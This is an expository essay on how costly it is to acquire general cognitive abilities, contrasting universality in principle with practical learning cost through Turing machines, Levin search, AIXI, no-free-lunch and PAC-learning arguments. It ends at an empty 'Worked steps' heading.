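# The cost of acquiring general cognitive abilities, and why universality in principle does not settle it

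## Being able to learn anything and paying to learn it

A person with a pencil, a list of instructions and enough paper can carry out any computer program by hand. This takes patience but no understanding, because they only have to find the rule for each symbol, write what it prescribes and go on to the next. The same person would be very unlikely to come up with long division if nobody had ever taught them arithmetic. Long division is a *cognitive strategy*, a reusable procedure for solving a class of problems. Other examples are sorting a pile by halves and planning backwards from a goal. The *acquisition cost* of a strategy is what it takes to obtain it, measured in units such as examples, attempts, computer operations, money or hours of human work.

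General cognitive abilities, such as reasoning, planning and learning from experience, are useful across many kinds of task. They can be acquired in three known ways. Biological evolution and some machine-learning methods search by trial and error. Other machine-learning methods extract abilities from very large collections of data. Human societies build up skills over generations and pass them on. A proof that a system could in principle learn anything does not establish how much time, data and computation each of these takes, which is an empirical question.

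### Universal machines

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alan Turing* traces the mathematical concept of computability to a paper Turing published in 1936–7. His imaginary machine has a paper tape divided into squares, a head that reads and writes one square at a time, and a finite table of rules. Each step depends only on the machine's current state and the symbol under the head. Two rules are enough to add one to a binary number, starting from its right-hand end: on a 1, write 0 and move left; on a 0 or a blank, write 1 and stop. They turn 1011 (eleven) into 1100 (twelve), and they work just as well on a number a million digits long, because neither rule depends on where the head is on the tape. According to *How Finite Brains Generalize Without Bound* (2026), this is why one finite table works on tapes of every length. It is also why a finite person can run any program, given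 enough paper.

A universal machine is a Turing machine that can read a description of any other Turing machine from its tape and imitate it. A system is *Turing-complete* if, given unlimited memory, it can simulate any Turing machine and so run any program. In *Computing machinery and intelligence*, Turing (1950) described digital computers as universal in much this sense, because they can mimic any other system that moves in steps between distinct states. Physical computers fall short of the ideal because limited memory and storage put some computable procedures out of their reach (*The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models*, 2025).

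*Universality in principle* is a slightly wider notion. A system has it if it could carry out, or eventually learn, any computation given unlimited time, memory and data. Carrying out a computation is different from learning it. A new laptop can run any program that fits in its memory, but it learns nothing until somebody installs a learning program. Even then, universality guarantees only that a suitable program exists and that the machine could run it. It doesn't specify which program to run or how to find it.

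The same gap appears in language models, the neural networks behind chatbots, which produce text one piece at a time. *Universal computation is intrinsic to language model decoding* (2026) argues that universality makes it possible for such a model to carry out any computable reasoning procedure. Training on natural language makes those procedures easier to access, and it accounts for nearly all the expense.

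Some philosophers deny that a computer can, even in principle, do whatever a brain does. The usual argument that it can is that brains are physical systems and physical systems are computable. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) disputes this argument and defends the view that artificial general intelligence (AGI) is impossible, not merely distant or difficult. If that is right, no amount of resources would be enough to build AGI. Even then, we would still need to ask how much evolution and culture it took to give people their general abilities.

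### The exchange between Hassabis and LeCun

In December 2025, Yann LeCun and Demis Hassabis argued publicly about how much universality in principle matters. LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then leaving Meta, said on a podcast that there is no such thing as general intelligence. He argued that people use the phrase to mean human-level intelligence, but that human intelligence is highly specialized and its generality is an illusion. Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect". The Decoder quotes both men in *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*.

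Hassabis accused LeCun of confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. In technical work on universal intelligence, the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter defined intelligence in 2007 as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, including every environment a computer could simulate. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) accordingly uses "universal AI" to mean the theoretical limit of superintelligence, far above AGI, which it places at roughly the level of the median human. Hassabis's claim about people is more modest and concerns architecture. He argues that a general system can, in the Turing-machine sense, learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data, and that both the human brain and today's foundation models (large networks trained on broad data) are approximate Turing machines. He also conceded the practical lesson of the no-free-lunch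 theorems, that any finite system must specialize to some degree around what it is learning.

LeCun, also on X, replied that he agreed a properly trained person with endless pens and paper is Turing-complete. But he argued that this person would be hopelessly inefficient at most computational problems, and that this inefficiency is decisive when resources are limited.

LeCun conceded less in a paper he co-wrote two months later. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) call the approximate Turing-completeness of brains "far from an obvious fact". The two positions may differ only in whether the brain has paper to write on, since a brain on its own has no endless tape. Their main argument, which doesn't depend on whether brains are Turing-complete, is that people have finite memory, time and attention, so they can handle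 "only a tiny sliver of possible problems" and represent an infinitesimal fraction of all possible functions.

There are 2^20 possible 20-bit inputs, about a million. A rule that answers yes or no to each input can give either answer for each one, so there are 2^1,048,576 such rules, and specifying an arbitrary one takes about a million bits. For 40-bit inputs, it takes about a trillion bits. As inputs get longer, the description soon exceeds any finite memory.

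The counting argument is sound as an argument about human limits, but the proportion of all functions that a learner can represent is a poor guide to how hard it would be for that learner to acquire the few that matter. Nearly all of those functions are patternless tables of answers that nobody would want to learn. Long division, by contrast, is a function on very large inputs, but its description fits on a page.

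LeCun and Hassabis both cite chess as evidence, but it supports neither of them as directly as they suggest. LeCun says people play badly because they lack the speed and memory to explore the tree of possible moves. That limits how well they can carry out a strategy, rather than whether they can learn one. A grandmaster could learn the rules of a chess program and work through them on paper, though a single move might take years. Hassabis replied that it is amazing that humans invented chess at all, along with science and the 747, using brains that evolved for hunting and gathering. Invention does bear on how people acquire abilities, but the 747 was the work of many people over generations, each building on what others had left behind. The example therefore shows what brains can achieve together with accumulated culture, but not how much of the achievement is due to either one.

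Hassabis and LeCun agree on several points. Hassabis accepts that finite systems specialize, and LeCun accepts the theoretical power of a person with paper. At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, both said that existing models fell short of human-level intelligence, and Fortune (2026) quoted Hassabis as saying they were "nowhere near" it. LeCun still expects machines to match humans one day in all domains, including science. He says so in *Learning Abstractions*, an interview published by LeCun and Manyika (2026), where he also maintains that human intelligence is "not general at all" because it consists of what evolution selected as useful for survival.

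The remaining disagreement is partly about whether "general" is a fair word for a learner that could learn anything in theory but learns only a narrow range of things in practice. The rest is a factual question about how many resources it takes to teach such a learner the things people care about. Neither man estimated that amount in any unit.

### Speed of learning as the measure

Goldfeder and colleagues want the field to replace AGI as its goal with *Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, a system that can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and can also adapt to useful tasks outside the human range. They would measure it by how quickly it acquires new skills. They argue that a checklist of skills would never end, because the space of possible skills is effectively unbounded, whereas a definition based on learning already implies what to measure.

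The proposal rests on the argument that a learner with finite energy that spreads it over infinitely many tasks has, in the limit, nothing left for any one of them, so a specialist will beat a generalist. This argument holds only to the extent that each task needs its own share of energy. If one strategy serves a thousand tasks, a learner has to acquire it only once. Goldfeder and colleagues acknowledge that learning several tasks together can help when the tasks share an underlying structure and can do harm when they compete for the same capacity. The resources needed for general abilities therefore depend largely on how much structure useful tasks share. Their evidence on this is suggestive at best. AlphaFold, the DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins, shows that a specialist can be excellent, but not how many resources a generalist of equal skill would have needed. The theory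 of planning provides better support, because even simple formal versions of the planning problem become intractable in the worst case. Goldfeder and colleagues infer that broad generality across arbitrary environments "has no reason to be computationally cheap", which is fair, though the environments people live in are hardly arbitrary.

The proposed measure also has gaps. It depends heavily on the phrase "useful tasks", but utility is explicitly left undefined. It doesn't specify whether adaptation time is counted in seconds, examples or attempts, and a faster computer reduces only the seconds. The most serious gap is that the measure leaves out earlier training. A model that learns a new task from ten examples may have first trained for months on much of the public internet, but speed of adaptation counts only the ten examples.

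An older definition, by the AI researcher François Chollet, avoids this. His paper *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) defines a system's intelligence as its "skill-acquisition efficiency" over a range of tasks, with respect to priors, experience and generalization difficulty. Goldfeder and colleagues quote this definition as the closest to their own, though they object to calling the result general and to using humans as the benchmark. A *prior* is whatever a learner favours before it sees any data, because of its design, genes or earlier training. Experience is the data or practice it then receives. Generalization difficulty is, roughly, how far the test situations are from anything its priors and experience have prepared it for.

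The definition is roughly a ratio of skill on difficult, unfamiliar tasks to priors and experience. Two systems that play a game equally well can therefore differ widely in intelligence if one started with a library of openings and the other with only the rules. The ARC-AGI puzzle tests, up to ARC-AGI-3 of 2026, apply this idea. In practice, the denominator is the hard part because there is no agreed way to measure the priors in a brain or a trained network.

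LeCun's wording has since moved closer to Chollet's. In May 2026 he argued that intelligence shows in solving new problems without prior training, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity "in the foothills of the singularity"*. Applied strictly, that criterion would exclude people, because a human adult approaches every new problem with an evolved brain and years of schooling.

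### Three routes to an ability

Trial and error is the oldest way to learn. A learner, or a population, produces variants, something in the world scores them, and the better ones become more common. In biological evolution, the variants are organisms and the score is how many offspring they leave. In *reinforcement learning*, a computer program makes attempts, receives scores, and adjusts itself to make the better-scoring attempts more likely. It is hard to work out which steps in an attempt deserve credit for the score. LeCun explains in LeCun and Manyika that a chess program has to play a whole game before it knows whether its moves were good, and must then work backwards from the result to correct its estimate of each position. A win or a loss gives the program at most one bit of information for judging dozens of moves. Scoring can also be laborious, because although a computer can check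 a program or a mathematical proof automatically, most other work needs a human judge.

Learning from large datasets spares the learner most of this searching. In *pre-training*, a model learns to predict the next piece of text, or other data, in a very large collection. The correct answer is already in the data, so the model gets feedback on every word, far more often than in a game that yields one result at the end. The older method, having experts write out the correct answers, becomes, in LeCun's words, "ridiculously expensive" as the range of questions widens, because there is always a long tail of questions that nobody thought to cover. Pre-training works better for some kinds of data than others. A model can assign a probability to each possible next word because the number of words is finite, but nobody knows how to do the same for every possible next frame of a video. LeCun had expected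 models to learn more from video and was surprised that text came first.

The third route is *cultural accumulation*, the build-up over generations of skills and knowledge that no individual could have found alone. People copy, teach and write things down, and they improve some of what they receive. They also choose whom to copy, often by how well that person performs, which researchers call *selective social learning*. The effort is spread across many people and long periods, and much of it went into attempts that left no trace. Datasets and culture overlap, since people wrote nearly all the text in a pre-training collection, and much of that text records strategies that earlier generations worked out.

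### Units of cost, and who pays

No single unit suits all three routes.

| Unit | What it counts | What to watch for |
|---|---|---|
| Examples | Items of data that a learner sees, such as labelled pictures or words of text | Some examples teach far more than others |
| Trials | Attempts that end in a success, a failure or a score | One trial may last a millisecond or a lifetime |
| Bits | Information; one bit answers a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely | Bits measure what a learner has to find out, not the work of finding it out |
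| FLOP | Single arithmetic operations on real numbers, the usual unit for the computation spent on training | For brains and for evolution, any figure rests on a debatable conversion |
| Money | Spending on hardware, energy, data and staff | Prices change, so a figure needs a date |
| Human time | Hours or years of learning, teaching or research | The count often leaves out those who tried and failed |

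A game of chess shows how poorly these measures convert into one another. It is a single trial, and its result carries one bit if the players are evenly matched and draws do not count. It may take two people an hour each, or a program playing against itself a fraction of a second and some number of FLOP that depends on the program. One learner can need a thousand times more games than another and still use less computation, money and time. *Sample efficiency*, meaning how few examples or trials a learner needs to reach a given level of skill, is therefore only one kind of efficiency.

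Any cost figure should also specify who bears the cost. *Inherited cost* is what someone or something else has already spent and the learner benefits from, while *newly paid cost* is what the learner spends itself. A child who learns long division in a few weeks of lessons spends those weeks, but inherits a brain that evolved and a method that earlier mathematicians developed. Machines also benefit from inherited cost. LeCun advises scientists with little data to take a model that others have pre-trained and adjust it to their experiment, because pre-training gives them a good starting point.

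*How Finite Brains Generalize Without Bound* describes an experiment in which the designers built a system's memory from theory and left only the controller, the part that decides the next step, to learn from data. After training on strings of at most five symbols, and with a larger memory attached, the system reversed a string of a million symbols without error. Very short strings were enough to teach the controller a procedure that works at any length, but the system did not have to learn its memory, which the designers had already made fit for universal computation.

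The resources needed to acquire a strategy also depend on whether anyone has found it before. First discovery means finding it with nobody to learn it from, while re-acquisition means learning it from a teacher, a text or a working example. LeCun gives an example in the same interview, though he uses it to make a point about choosing good representations. Early astronomers predicted the positions of the planets quite well, but with complicated rules, because some planets at times appear to travel backwards. If the Sun is in the middle, this backward motion should appear whenever the Earth overtakes another planet. Astronomers took many centuries to settle on that picture, but a pupil can now learn it in one lesson. To forecast when machines will match existing human skills, we may need to estimate only the resources for re-acquisition, but to forecast when they will find strategies unknown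 to anyone, we need to estimate the resources for first discovery.

The two distinctions are independent. A mathematician who proves a new theorem makes a first discovery, but she inherits an enormous amount of earlier work. A program that learns chess only from games against itself inherits much less, and a good part of its training goes into rediscovering openings that have been in books for centuries.

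## What theory guarantees about universal systems and the cost of blind search

Mathematicians have proved that several kinds of neural network are universal. A neural network consists of simple units that pass numbers to one another. What it computes depends on its *weights*, the adjustable numbers that set how strongly each unit influences the next. The proofs establish that suitable weights exist, but none of them gives a way to find them with a feasible amount of computation.

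The best-known results, from 1989, concern *universal approximation*. A network with a single layer of units between input and output can match any continuous function over a bounded range of inputs as closely as desired if the layer is wide enough. The construction is easiest to see for rules that answer yes or no to a string of bits. The network has one middle unit for each input whose answer is yes. Each unit's weights make it respond to that input alone, and the network outputs yes whenever any unit responds. A typical rule on 20-bit inputs answers yes to about half a million of them, so this network needs about half a million units. Its weights are the table of answers in another form, so setting them requires already knowing every answer. Goel, Kakade and colleagues (2022), in *Recurrent Convolutional Neural Networks Learn Succinct Learning Algorithms*, point out that plain lookup tables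 are universal in the same sense but are of little use for predicting an answer that nobody has entered.

Recurrent networks feed their own state back into themselves, so they can run for as many steps as a problem requires. Hava Siegelmann and Eduardo Sontag proved in 1995 that such networks are Turing-complete. They did this by storing the whole tape of a Turing machine in the digits of a single number. A tape of a million squares then requires a number accurate to about a million digits, whereas ordinary hardware stores a number in 64 bits or fewer.

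The transformer, the design behind today's language models, passes its input through a fixed number of layers, so one pass can perform only a fixed number of sequential steps. Proofs that transformers are Turing-complete therefore assume that the layers can be repeated, or that the network can write out intermediate results and read them back in. Imitating a machine that runs for a billion steps can then take a billion passes. The earlier proofs also assume exact arithmetic.

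Later proofs hold the weights fixed and vary only the prompt, the text that the model receives. They show that there is a single transformer that can compute any computable function, given the right prompt and no limit on how much it writes. The prompt acts as the program, and someone still has to find the right one for each function.

Goel and colleagues describe a 2021 proof by Colin Wei and colleagues that transformers can represent time-limited Turing machines in a way that also allows learning from few examples. The number of examples needed grows only with the logarithm of the machine's running time. But this bound does not limit the computation it takes to find weights that fit those examples.

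A universal system can also be very simple. *The End of Radical Concept Nativism* (Rule and Piantadosi, 2025) gives the example of Rule 110, a row of black and white cells in which each cell's next colour depends on its present colour and those of its two neighbours. There are eight possible combinations, so eight yes-or-no entries, or one byte, specify the whole rule. With the right starting pattern, this system can carry out any computation. Since one byte can specify a universal system, universality can't be what makes general ability hard to acquire. In Rule 110, the difficulty lies in the starting pattern, which has to contain the program.

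### Levin's universal search

In 1973, Leonid Levin described a method that finds programs. It works on any problem whose solutions a computer can check, and it requires no insight into the problem. The method tries every program and gives shorter ones more time.

Programs here are strings of bits, and no complete program is the beginning of another. In round k, the search runs every program of length l ≤ k for 2^(k − l) steps and checks any output. In round 10, for example, a 3-bit program gets 128 steps and a 10-bit program gets one. Each program therefore gets running time in proportion to 2^−l. If nothing passes the check, the next round doubles each program's time. Because no program is the beginning of another, the values of 2^−l add up to at most one, so round k takes at most 2^k steps in all.

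Suppose a program of L bits solves the problem in t steps. It first gets enough time to finish in the round k where 2^(k − L) reaches t. All the rounds up to and including that one take about 2^L × t steps, to within a factor of four, plus the time for checking.

The factor 2^L depends on the length of the program but not on the size of the problem, so the search is slower than the best program by the same factor on large problems as on small ones. But the factor is usually enormous. A 20-bit program that runs for 1,000 steps takes about a billion steps to find, or roughly a second on an ordinary computer. A 100-bit program with the same running time takes about 10^33 steps, which would take a supercomputer doing 10^18 steps a second some 40 million years.

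A common estimate puts the computation in all of biological evolution at 10^41 operations. At one operation per candidate, a blind search with that much computation could try every program of only about 136 bits, or 17 bytes, because 2^136 is about 9 × 10^40. The phrase "planning backwards" takes 18 bytes as plain text. One operation per candidate is also far too generous, since running and checking even a trivial program takes more.

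The conclusion hardly depends on the estimate, because a billion times as many operations would take enumeration only about 30 bits further, or less than four bytes. A page of instructions for long division is about 2,000 bytes, and compression is unlikely to bring it anywhere near 17. Any successful search for a complex ability, whether by evolution or by a machine, must therefore have been guided rather than blind, for example by partial solutions that already scored better or by large building blocks available from the start.

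The calculation does not estimate how much computation a search with such guidance would need. It also assumes a search for one particular program, while in practice many programs may do the same job. If one candidate in a thousand works, a blind search needs about a thousand tries, however long the candidates are. The number of tries depends on the share of candidates that work, and for most abilities nobody knows that share. It also depends on the programming language. Goel and colleagues call enumeration "completely infeasible" in normal programming languages because a random string would almost never even be a valid program.

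### A network that competes with every small learning program

Researchers have long known how to turn Levin's idea into a learning method that lists all programs up to a fixed size, runs each on the training data, and keeps the one that predicts best on held-out examples. Goel and colleagues built a search of this kind into a neural network.

A learning method is called *Turing-optimal* if it meets two conditions. First, it must run in polynomial time, which grows no faster than a fixed power of the amount of data. Second, for every fixed program size, its error must, with high probability, come arbitrarily close to that of the best polynomial-time learning program of that size, given enough extra examples. Unlike Turing-completeness, which concerns only what a network can represent, regardless of running time, Turing-optimality concerns what a network learns and requires it to learn efficiently.

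The candidates in this search are learning programs rather than finished predictors. Learning programs have much shorter descriptions, so there are far fewer of them to try. The weights of a modern network can take up nearly a terabyte, whereas the code that trained it may take up only kilobytes.

The construction works because a Turing machine changes its tape only near the head. Goel and colleagues lay the tape out as a grid and repeatedly apply one small filter to each three-by-three patch of cells. With the right weights, each application reproduces one step of the machine, and enough applications run the whole program. The filter has few weights no matter how large the grid is.

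In this design, ordinary training by stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts the weights slightly after each example to reduce the error, only stores the examples in the first layer. Random search finds the learning program itself. The procedure draws the filter's weights at random, trains the network, tests it on held-back examples and starts again. After enough restarts, one of the filters will very probably perform at least as well as the best program of the chosen size. For example, the network can learn parity (whether a hidden subset of the bits contains an odd number of ones), which ordinary gradient training fails to learn.

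For any fixed program size, the number of restarts counts as a constant, so the method still runs in polynomial time. But the constant grows steeply with program size, and Goel and colleagues acknowledge that their constants are much too large for practical use. A method can therefore run in polynomial time and still need an impractical amount of computation to find a long program, because the difficulty of finding it is absorbed into the constant, which the definition of polynomial time ignores.

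In 2020, Emmanuel Abbe and Colin Sandon published a construction that seems to need less computation. They showed how to set a network's starting weights so that training makes it imitate any given learning algorithm. This requires no restarts, but only because the designer supplies the algorithm, and the analysis doesn't count the work of finding it.

Goel and colleagues also describe a way to avoid searching again for each new problem, which is to test every random filter on several learning problems of the same sort and keep the one with the best average. That filter will probably do well on further problems of that sort. They suspect that for algorithmic problems "exhaustive search may be unavoidable", but their theorem shows only that exhaustive search is enough, and leaves open whether a cleverer method would be too.

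### Ideal learners with unlimited computation

Ray Solomonoff's theory of induction, from the 1960s, gives programs the same weights as Levin's search but uses the weights for prediction. In a simple version, the predictor starts with every program that prints a sequence of bits and gives a program of length l the weight 2^−l. It discards a program as soon as its output disagrees with the data. It then predicts whichever value of the next bit has more total weight among the remaining programs.

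Suppose a program of K bits generates the data. The predictor is wrong only when programs holding at least half of the remaining weight are wrong, and it then discards those programs. The total weight starts at no more than 1 and never falls below 2^−K, because the true program is never discarded. The predictor therefore makes at most K mistakes, however long the sequence is.

*Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) illustrates the preference for short programs with the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8. Most people would continue with 10. The formula 2k^4 − 20k^3 + 70k^2 − 98k + 48 fits the four numbers equally well and gives 58 next, but the rule "add two" is much shorter.

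Solomonoff's predictor makes very few mistakes, but it would need infinite computation. Weighing the programs requires determining what each will print next, and some run forever without printing anything more. Turing proved that no general method can identify all such programs.

AIXI, which Hutter devised, extends the scheme from prediction to action. At every step it considers each environment that a computer could simulate, weighs it by its simplicity and by how well it fits events so far, works through all possible futures, and takes the action with the highest expected reward. Legg and Hutter turned the same weighting into a measure of intelligence. The *universal intelligence* of an agent π is

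Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

where the sum runs over all computable environments μ whose total reward cannot exceed 1. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in an environment, and K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight.

Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence favours breadth. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue would score very low despite its excellent chess, because it fails in even the simplest environments outside the game. A crude learner that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward would score higher. Legg and Hutter don't settle how humans would score, but they suggest that the score may not be especially high, since much of the brain specializes in processing input from the human senses.

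AIXI has the highest possible score by construction, but nobody can build it. K is uncomputable, so Υ is too. Even if K were known, computing AIXI's expectations would be infeasible in practice. Legg and Hutter also deliberately left efficiency out of the measure. They write of an agent that might work from a gigantic table of ready-made answers, "We simply do not care whether the agent is efficient". That is a defensible choice for a measure of what an agent can achieve, but two agents with the same score may have taken vastly different amounts of experience and computation to produce. Chollet's definition is meant to capture that difference.

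Legg and Hutter mention computable substitutes for K that count running time as well as length. Levin's version adds the logarithm of the running time to the program's length. For a program of L bits that runs for t steps, this is the logarithm of 2^L × t, so it measures how long his search would take to find the program.

### No free lunch

Weighting by simplicity is a strong prior, and the no-free-lunch theorems show that a learner needs some prior of this kind. David Wolpert and William Macready's 1997 theorem covers search over a finite set of candidates with a finite set of possible scores. It shows that any two search methods that never test the same candidate twice have the same average performance after the same number of tests. The average is taken over every possible way of assigning scores to candidates, and the result holds for any performance measure that depends only on the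 scores found. Wolpert had proved a counterpart for learning in 1996, which shows that if every possible target function is equally likely, all learners have the same expected error on inputs outside their training data.

For example, there are eight possible 3-bit inputs, and 256 rules that answer yes or no to each. Suppose a learner has seen the right answers for seven of the inputs. Exactly two rules still fit, and they disagree about the eighth input. Any prediction would be right under one rule and wrong under the other, so the learner can do no better than chance.

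If the world's problems were drawn uniformly from all possible problems, blind enumeration would on average be as good as any other search. But evolution and human inventors have found things far beyond the reach of blind enumeration. Unless they were extremely lucky, their problems must have had structure that a search could exploit. This is the usual reply to the claim that the no-free-lunch theorems prove general intelligence impossible. Legg and Hutter give a version of it, arguing that the theorems do not apply to universal intelligence because it does not weight all environments equally.

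The reply succeeds, but it leaves open which weighting to use instead. Weighting environments by simplicity still requires choosing a machine, because the length of the shortest program that describes an environment depends on the machine that runs it. Legg and Hutter note that changing the machine adds at most the length of a program that translates between the two, which they expect to be small for reasonable machines. Yet in their formula, ten extra bits reduce an environment's weight by a factor of about a thousand.

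*The Relativity of AGI* (Majumdar, 2026) generalizes the point. It defines AGI as a relation between an agent, a family of tasks, a probability distribution over those tasks, a scoring method, and a budget that covers computation, memory, samples, time and tool use. It then gives an elementary proof that every claim of generality depends on the task distribution. If an agent scores higher on one task than on another, and the pass mark lies between the two scores, the agent passes when only the first task comes up and fails when only the second does. The highest average score that can be guaranteed for an agent, whatever the distribution, is its score on its worst task.

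Majumdar also concludes that arbitrarily small changes in the task distribution can destroy an agent's generality, which overstates the theorem. Suppose the definition lets an agent fail on 5% of tasks, and the agent now succeeds on every task it meets. It stays within that limit until tasks it can't do make up more than 5% of the distribution.

The main result is sound and applies to people as much as to machines. It implies that an estimate of the resources needed to acquire "general" abilities is incomplete unless it specifies the tasks and the budget. It doesn't show whether the tasks people care about can be learned with few resources.

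### How a universal mind can learn something new

A universal system can already express every computation, so it isn't obvious what it gains by learning. The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that learning can't give a system new concepts. In his view, learning a concept means forming and testing a hypothesis, and a learner can only test hypotheses it can already express. He concluded that nearly all the concepts we have single words for, including CARBURETOR, are innate.

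Rule and Piantadosi accept that learning can't add to what people could express in principle, because they believe human minds are already Turing-universal. Their evidence is that people can learn universal formalisms, such as Turing machines and programming languages, and reason about how they behave. Goldfeder and colleagues would dispute the claim that the brain is universal, which they think is far from obvious. Rule and Piantadosi also make an argument about limited minds, which holds up better.

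Rule and Piantadosi imagine a mind that can combine at most five symbols at once, so a concept that takes six is out of its reach. The mind then builds two groups of three symbols and names each group. It can now express the six-symbol concept by combining the two names, even though its basic operations have not changed. Psychologists call this chunking. They also cite recent computer models that learn this way, building up a library of named parts even though their starting operations are already universal.

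Rule and Piantadosi's account of what it means to have a concept measures the gain in bits. They compare three word processors, each with a full keyboard and so able to produce any text. To produce *The Hobbit* on an ordinary one, a typist must supply about 489,000 characters, which they estimate at 587,000 bits after accounting for the regularities of English. The second also has an unlabelled button for each of the book's roughly 4,850 sentences, so the user has to supply only their order, which takes about 52,400 bits. (Rule and Piantadosi give 36,316, but that is the natural logarithm of the number of possible orders, and a count in bits requires the logarithm to base 2.) The third has a button for each of the nineteen chapters, so the user needs to supply only 57 bits.

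All three programs have the same expressive power, but they differ in how much information must still come from outside. Rule and Piantadosi propose that a mind possesses a concept more fully the less outside information it needs to select that concept, relative to the concept's total content. On this view, learning can increase possession even in a mind that could express everything from the start.

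How hard those 57 bits are to find depends on what the searcher already knows. A reader who knows the order of the chapters, or learns it from someone who does, can enter it in seconds by pressing nineteen buttons. Someone who doesn't know the order but would recognize the right text on sight faces about 1.2 × 10^17 possible orders. A blind search testing a billion orders a second would take about four years to try them all. With the sentence buttons, there are about 2^52,400 orders, so a blind search would never finish in practice.

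Ready-made parts therefore shorten the search as well as the typing, because they reduce L in Levin's formula and each bit saved halves the search. But somebody has to make the parts. The programmer who installs the chapter buttons needs the full text of the book, which Tolkien had to write.

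## What theory says about learning from examples at a feasible cost

A blind search gains almost no information from a failed candidate, whereas each example given to a learner eliminates every rule that disagrees with it. But even when a set of examples determines the answer, no feasible computation may be able to find it. The number of examples a learner needs and the amount of computation it needs are therefore separate requirements, and they can differ enormously.

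### How many examples determine the answer

In 1984, Leslie Valiant defined learning in a way that made precise both the number of examples and the amount of computation it requires. A hidden rule labels random inputs from some source, and the learner sees the inputs with their labels. The learner is *probably approximately correct* (PAC) if, with probability at least 1 − δ, it finds a rule that is wrong on at most a fraction ε of new inputs from the same source. Valiant also required the learner to run in polynomial time, but we can count the examples it needs without that requirement.

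Suppose the hidden rule belongs to a finite set H of candidates. A bad candidate, meaning one that is wrong on more than a fraction ε of inputs, fits one random example with probability less than 1 − ε. It fits m independent examples with probability less than (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm). Since H contains at most |H| bad candidates, the chance that any of them fits all the examples is at most |H| × e^(−εm). This chance is no more than δ once

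m ≥ (1/ε) × (ln |H| + ln(1/δ))

Once there are enough examples, any candidate that fits all of them will do. The number of examples required grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidates, that is, with the number of bits needed to name one.

*PAC-Learning Gains of Turing Machines over Circuits and Neural Networks* (Pinon, Jungers and Delvenne, 2022) applies this argument to programs. A learner that always picks the shortest program that fits the data needs a number of examples roughly proportional to the length of the shortest program for the hidden rule. A page of instructions for long division has about 16,000 bits. By the formula above, 1.1 million examples are enough to learn any rule of that length to 99% accuracy with 99% confidence, even though there are 2^16,000 candidates.

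The number of examples a learner needs also depends on the language in which it writes its candidate rules. A program can repeat a step with a loop, whereas a logic circuit, or a simple neural network that never reuses its weights, needs a separate copy of the step for each repetition. Pinon and colleagues prove that, for some rules, a learner that uses circuits therefore needs more examples than one that uses programs, by a factor at least proportional to the length of the input. Whether the factor can grow faster is an open question.

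They deliberately leave out the computation needed to find the shortest program that fits the examples, and a search like Levin's could never find a 16,000-bit program in practice.

### A hidden parity rule

Suppose each input is a string of 100 random bits, and the answer is yes if ten particular bits contain an odd number of ones. The learner knows that the rule has this form but not which ten positions count. There are about 1.7 × 10^13 ways to choose them, so specifying one choice takes 44 bits of information.

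A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit, so the learner needs at least 44 examples to be sure of the rule. Any two parity rules disagree on exactly half of all inputs, so each example eliminates about half of the remaining wrong candidates. After 54 examples, only ten more than the minimum, the chance that any wrong candidate remains is below one in a thousand.

Testing the candidates one at a time would take up to five hours at a billion tests a second. If 20 out of 200 positions matter, about 100 examples would still determine the answer, but there are about 1.6 × 10^27 candidates, and the same search would take up to 50 billion years.

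Linear algebra finds the ten positions that count with far less computation. Each position gets an unknown that equals 1 if the position counts and 0 if it does not. Each example then shows whether the unknowns at the positions where the input has a one add up to an odd or an even number, which is a linear equation in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0. About 110 examples will almost always supply enough independent equations to determine all 100 unknowns. Elimination, the school method of subtracting equations from one another, then solves them in roughly a million single-bit operations, or about eight million for 200 positions. Elimination avoids the search entirely, but it needs about twice as many examples as the minimum because it ignores the fact that only ten positions count.

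This method fails if some of the answers are wrong. With 10% errors, the examples still contain enough information, though the minimum number needed about doubles. But elimination keeps adding equations together, and the sum of 50 such equations is correct barely more than half the time. Nobody knows a polynomial-time method for noisy parity in general, and cryptographers have designed encryption schemes on the assumption that there isn't one.

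### Learners that see only averages

In 1993, Michael Kearns introduced a model of learning that tolerates such errors. A learner in this model makes *statistical queries* instead of seeing individual examples. In each query, it asks for the average, over the whole source, of some quantity that depends on an input and its answer. For instance, it might ask how often the answer is yes when bit 7 is a one. The reply is accurate only to within a tolerance τ.

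For the parity rule, that reply is 50% whether or not bit 7 counts. Even if a learner has correctly guessed nine of the ten positions, the parity of those nine bits matches the answer exactly half the time. Only the full set of ten does better than chance, so a partly correct guess gives the learner nothing to build on.

More elaborate queries don't help much either. For any query whose values lie between −1 and 1, each possible parity rule shifts the query's average by some amount from what random answers would give. The squares of these shifts add up to at most 1 because different parity rules are uncorrelated, so at most 1/τ² rules can shift the average by more than τ. A reply that matches random answers is within tolerance for all the other rules and eliminates none of them.

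With a tolerance of 0.01, each query eliminates at most 10,000 candidates, so eliminating all 1.7 × 10^13 takes about 1.7 billion queries. Each query requires estimating an average to within 0.01, which takes about 10,000 examples. The learner therefore has to process examples about 1.7 × 10^13 times, which is about as much work as testing every candidate. A finer tolerance reduces the number of queries but increases the examples needed for each by the same factor, so the total stays the same.

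Gradient descent is close to this model because each gradient is an average over a batch of examples. The limit applies when the batches are large and the arithmetic is noisy or coarse, but it does not cover every form of gradient training. For example, some of Abbe and Sandon's specially prepared networks carry out elimination. Abbe and colleagues showed in 2021 that with small enough batches and fine enough precision, gradient training can in principle do whatever an efficient learner can do with individual examples, though this again requires a network designed for the purpose.

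Ordinary networks seem to stay close to the statistical-query limit. In 2022, Boaz Barak and colleagues trained several standard kinds of network on parity rules with a few hidden positions. The networks learned the rules, but the number of training steps they needed grew steeply with the number of hidden positions, roughly in line with the limit. Accuracy typically stayed near chance for a long time and then rose suddenly.

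### Worked steps

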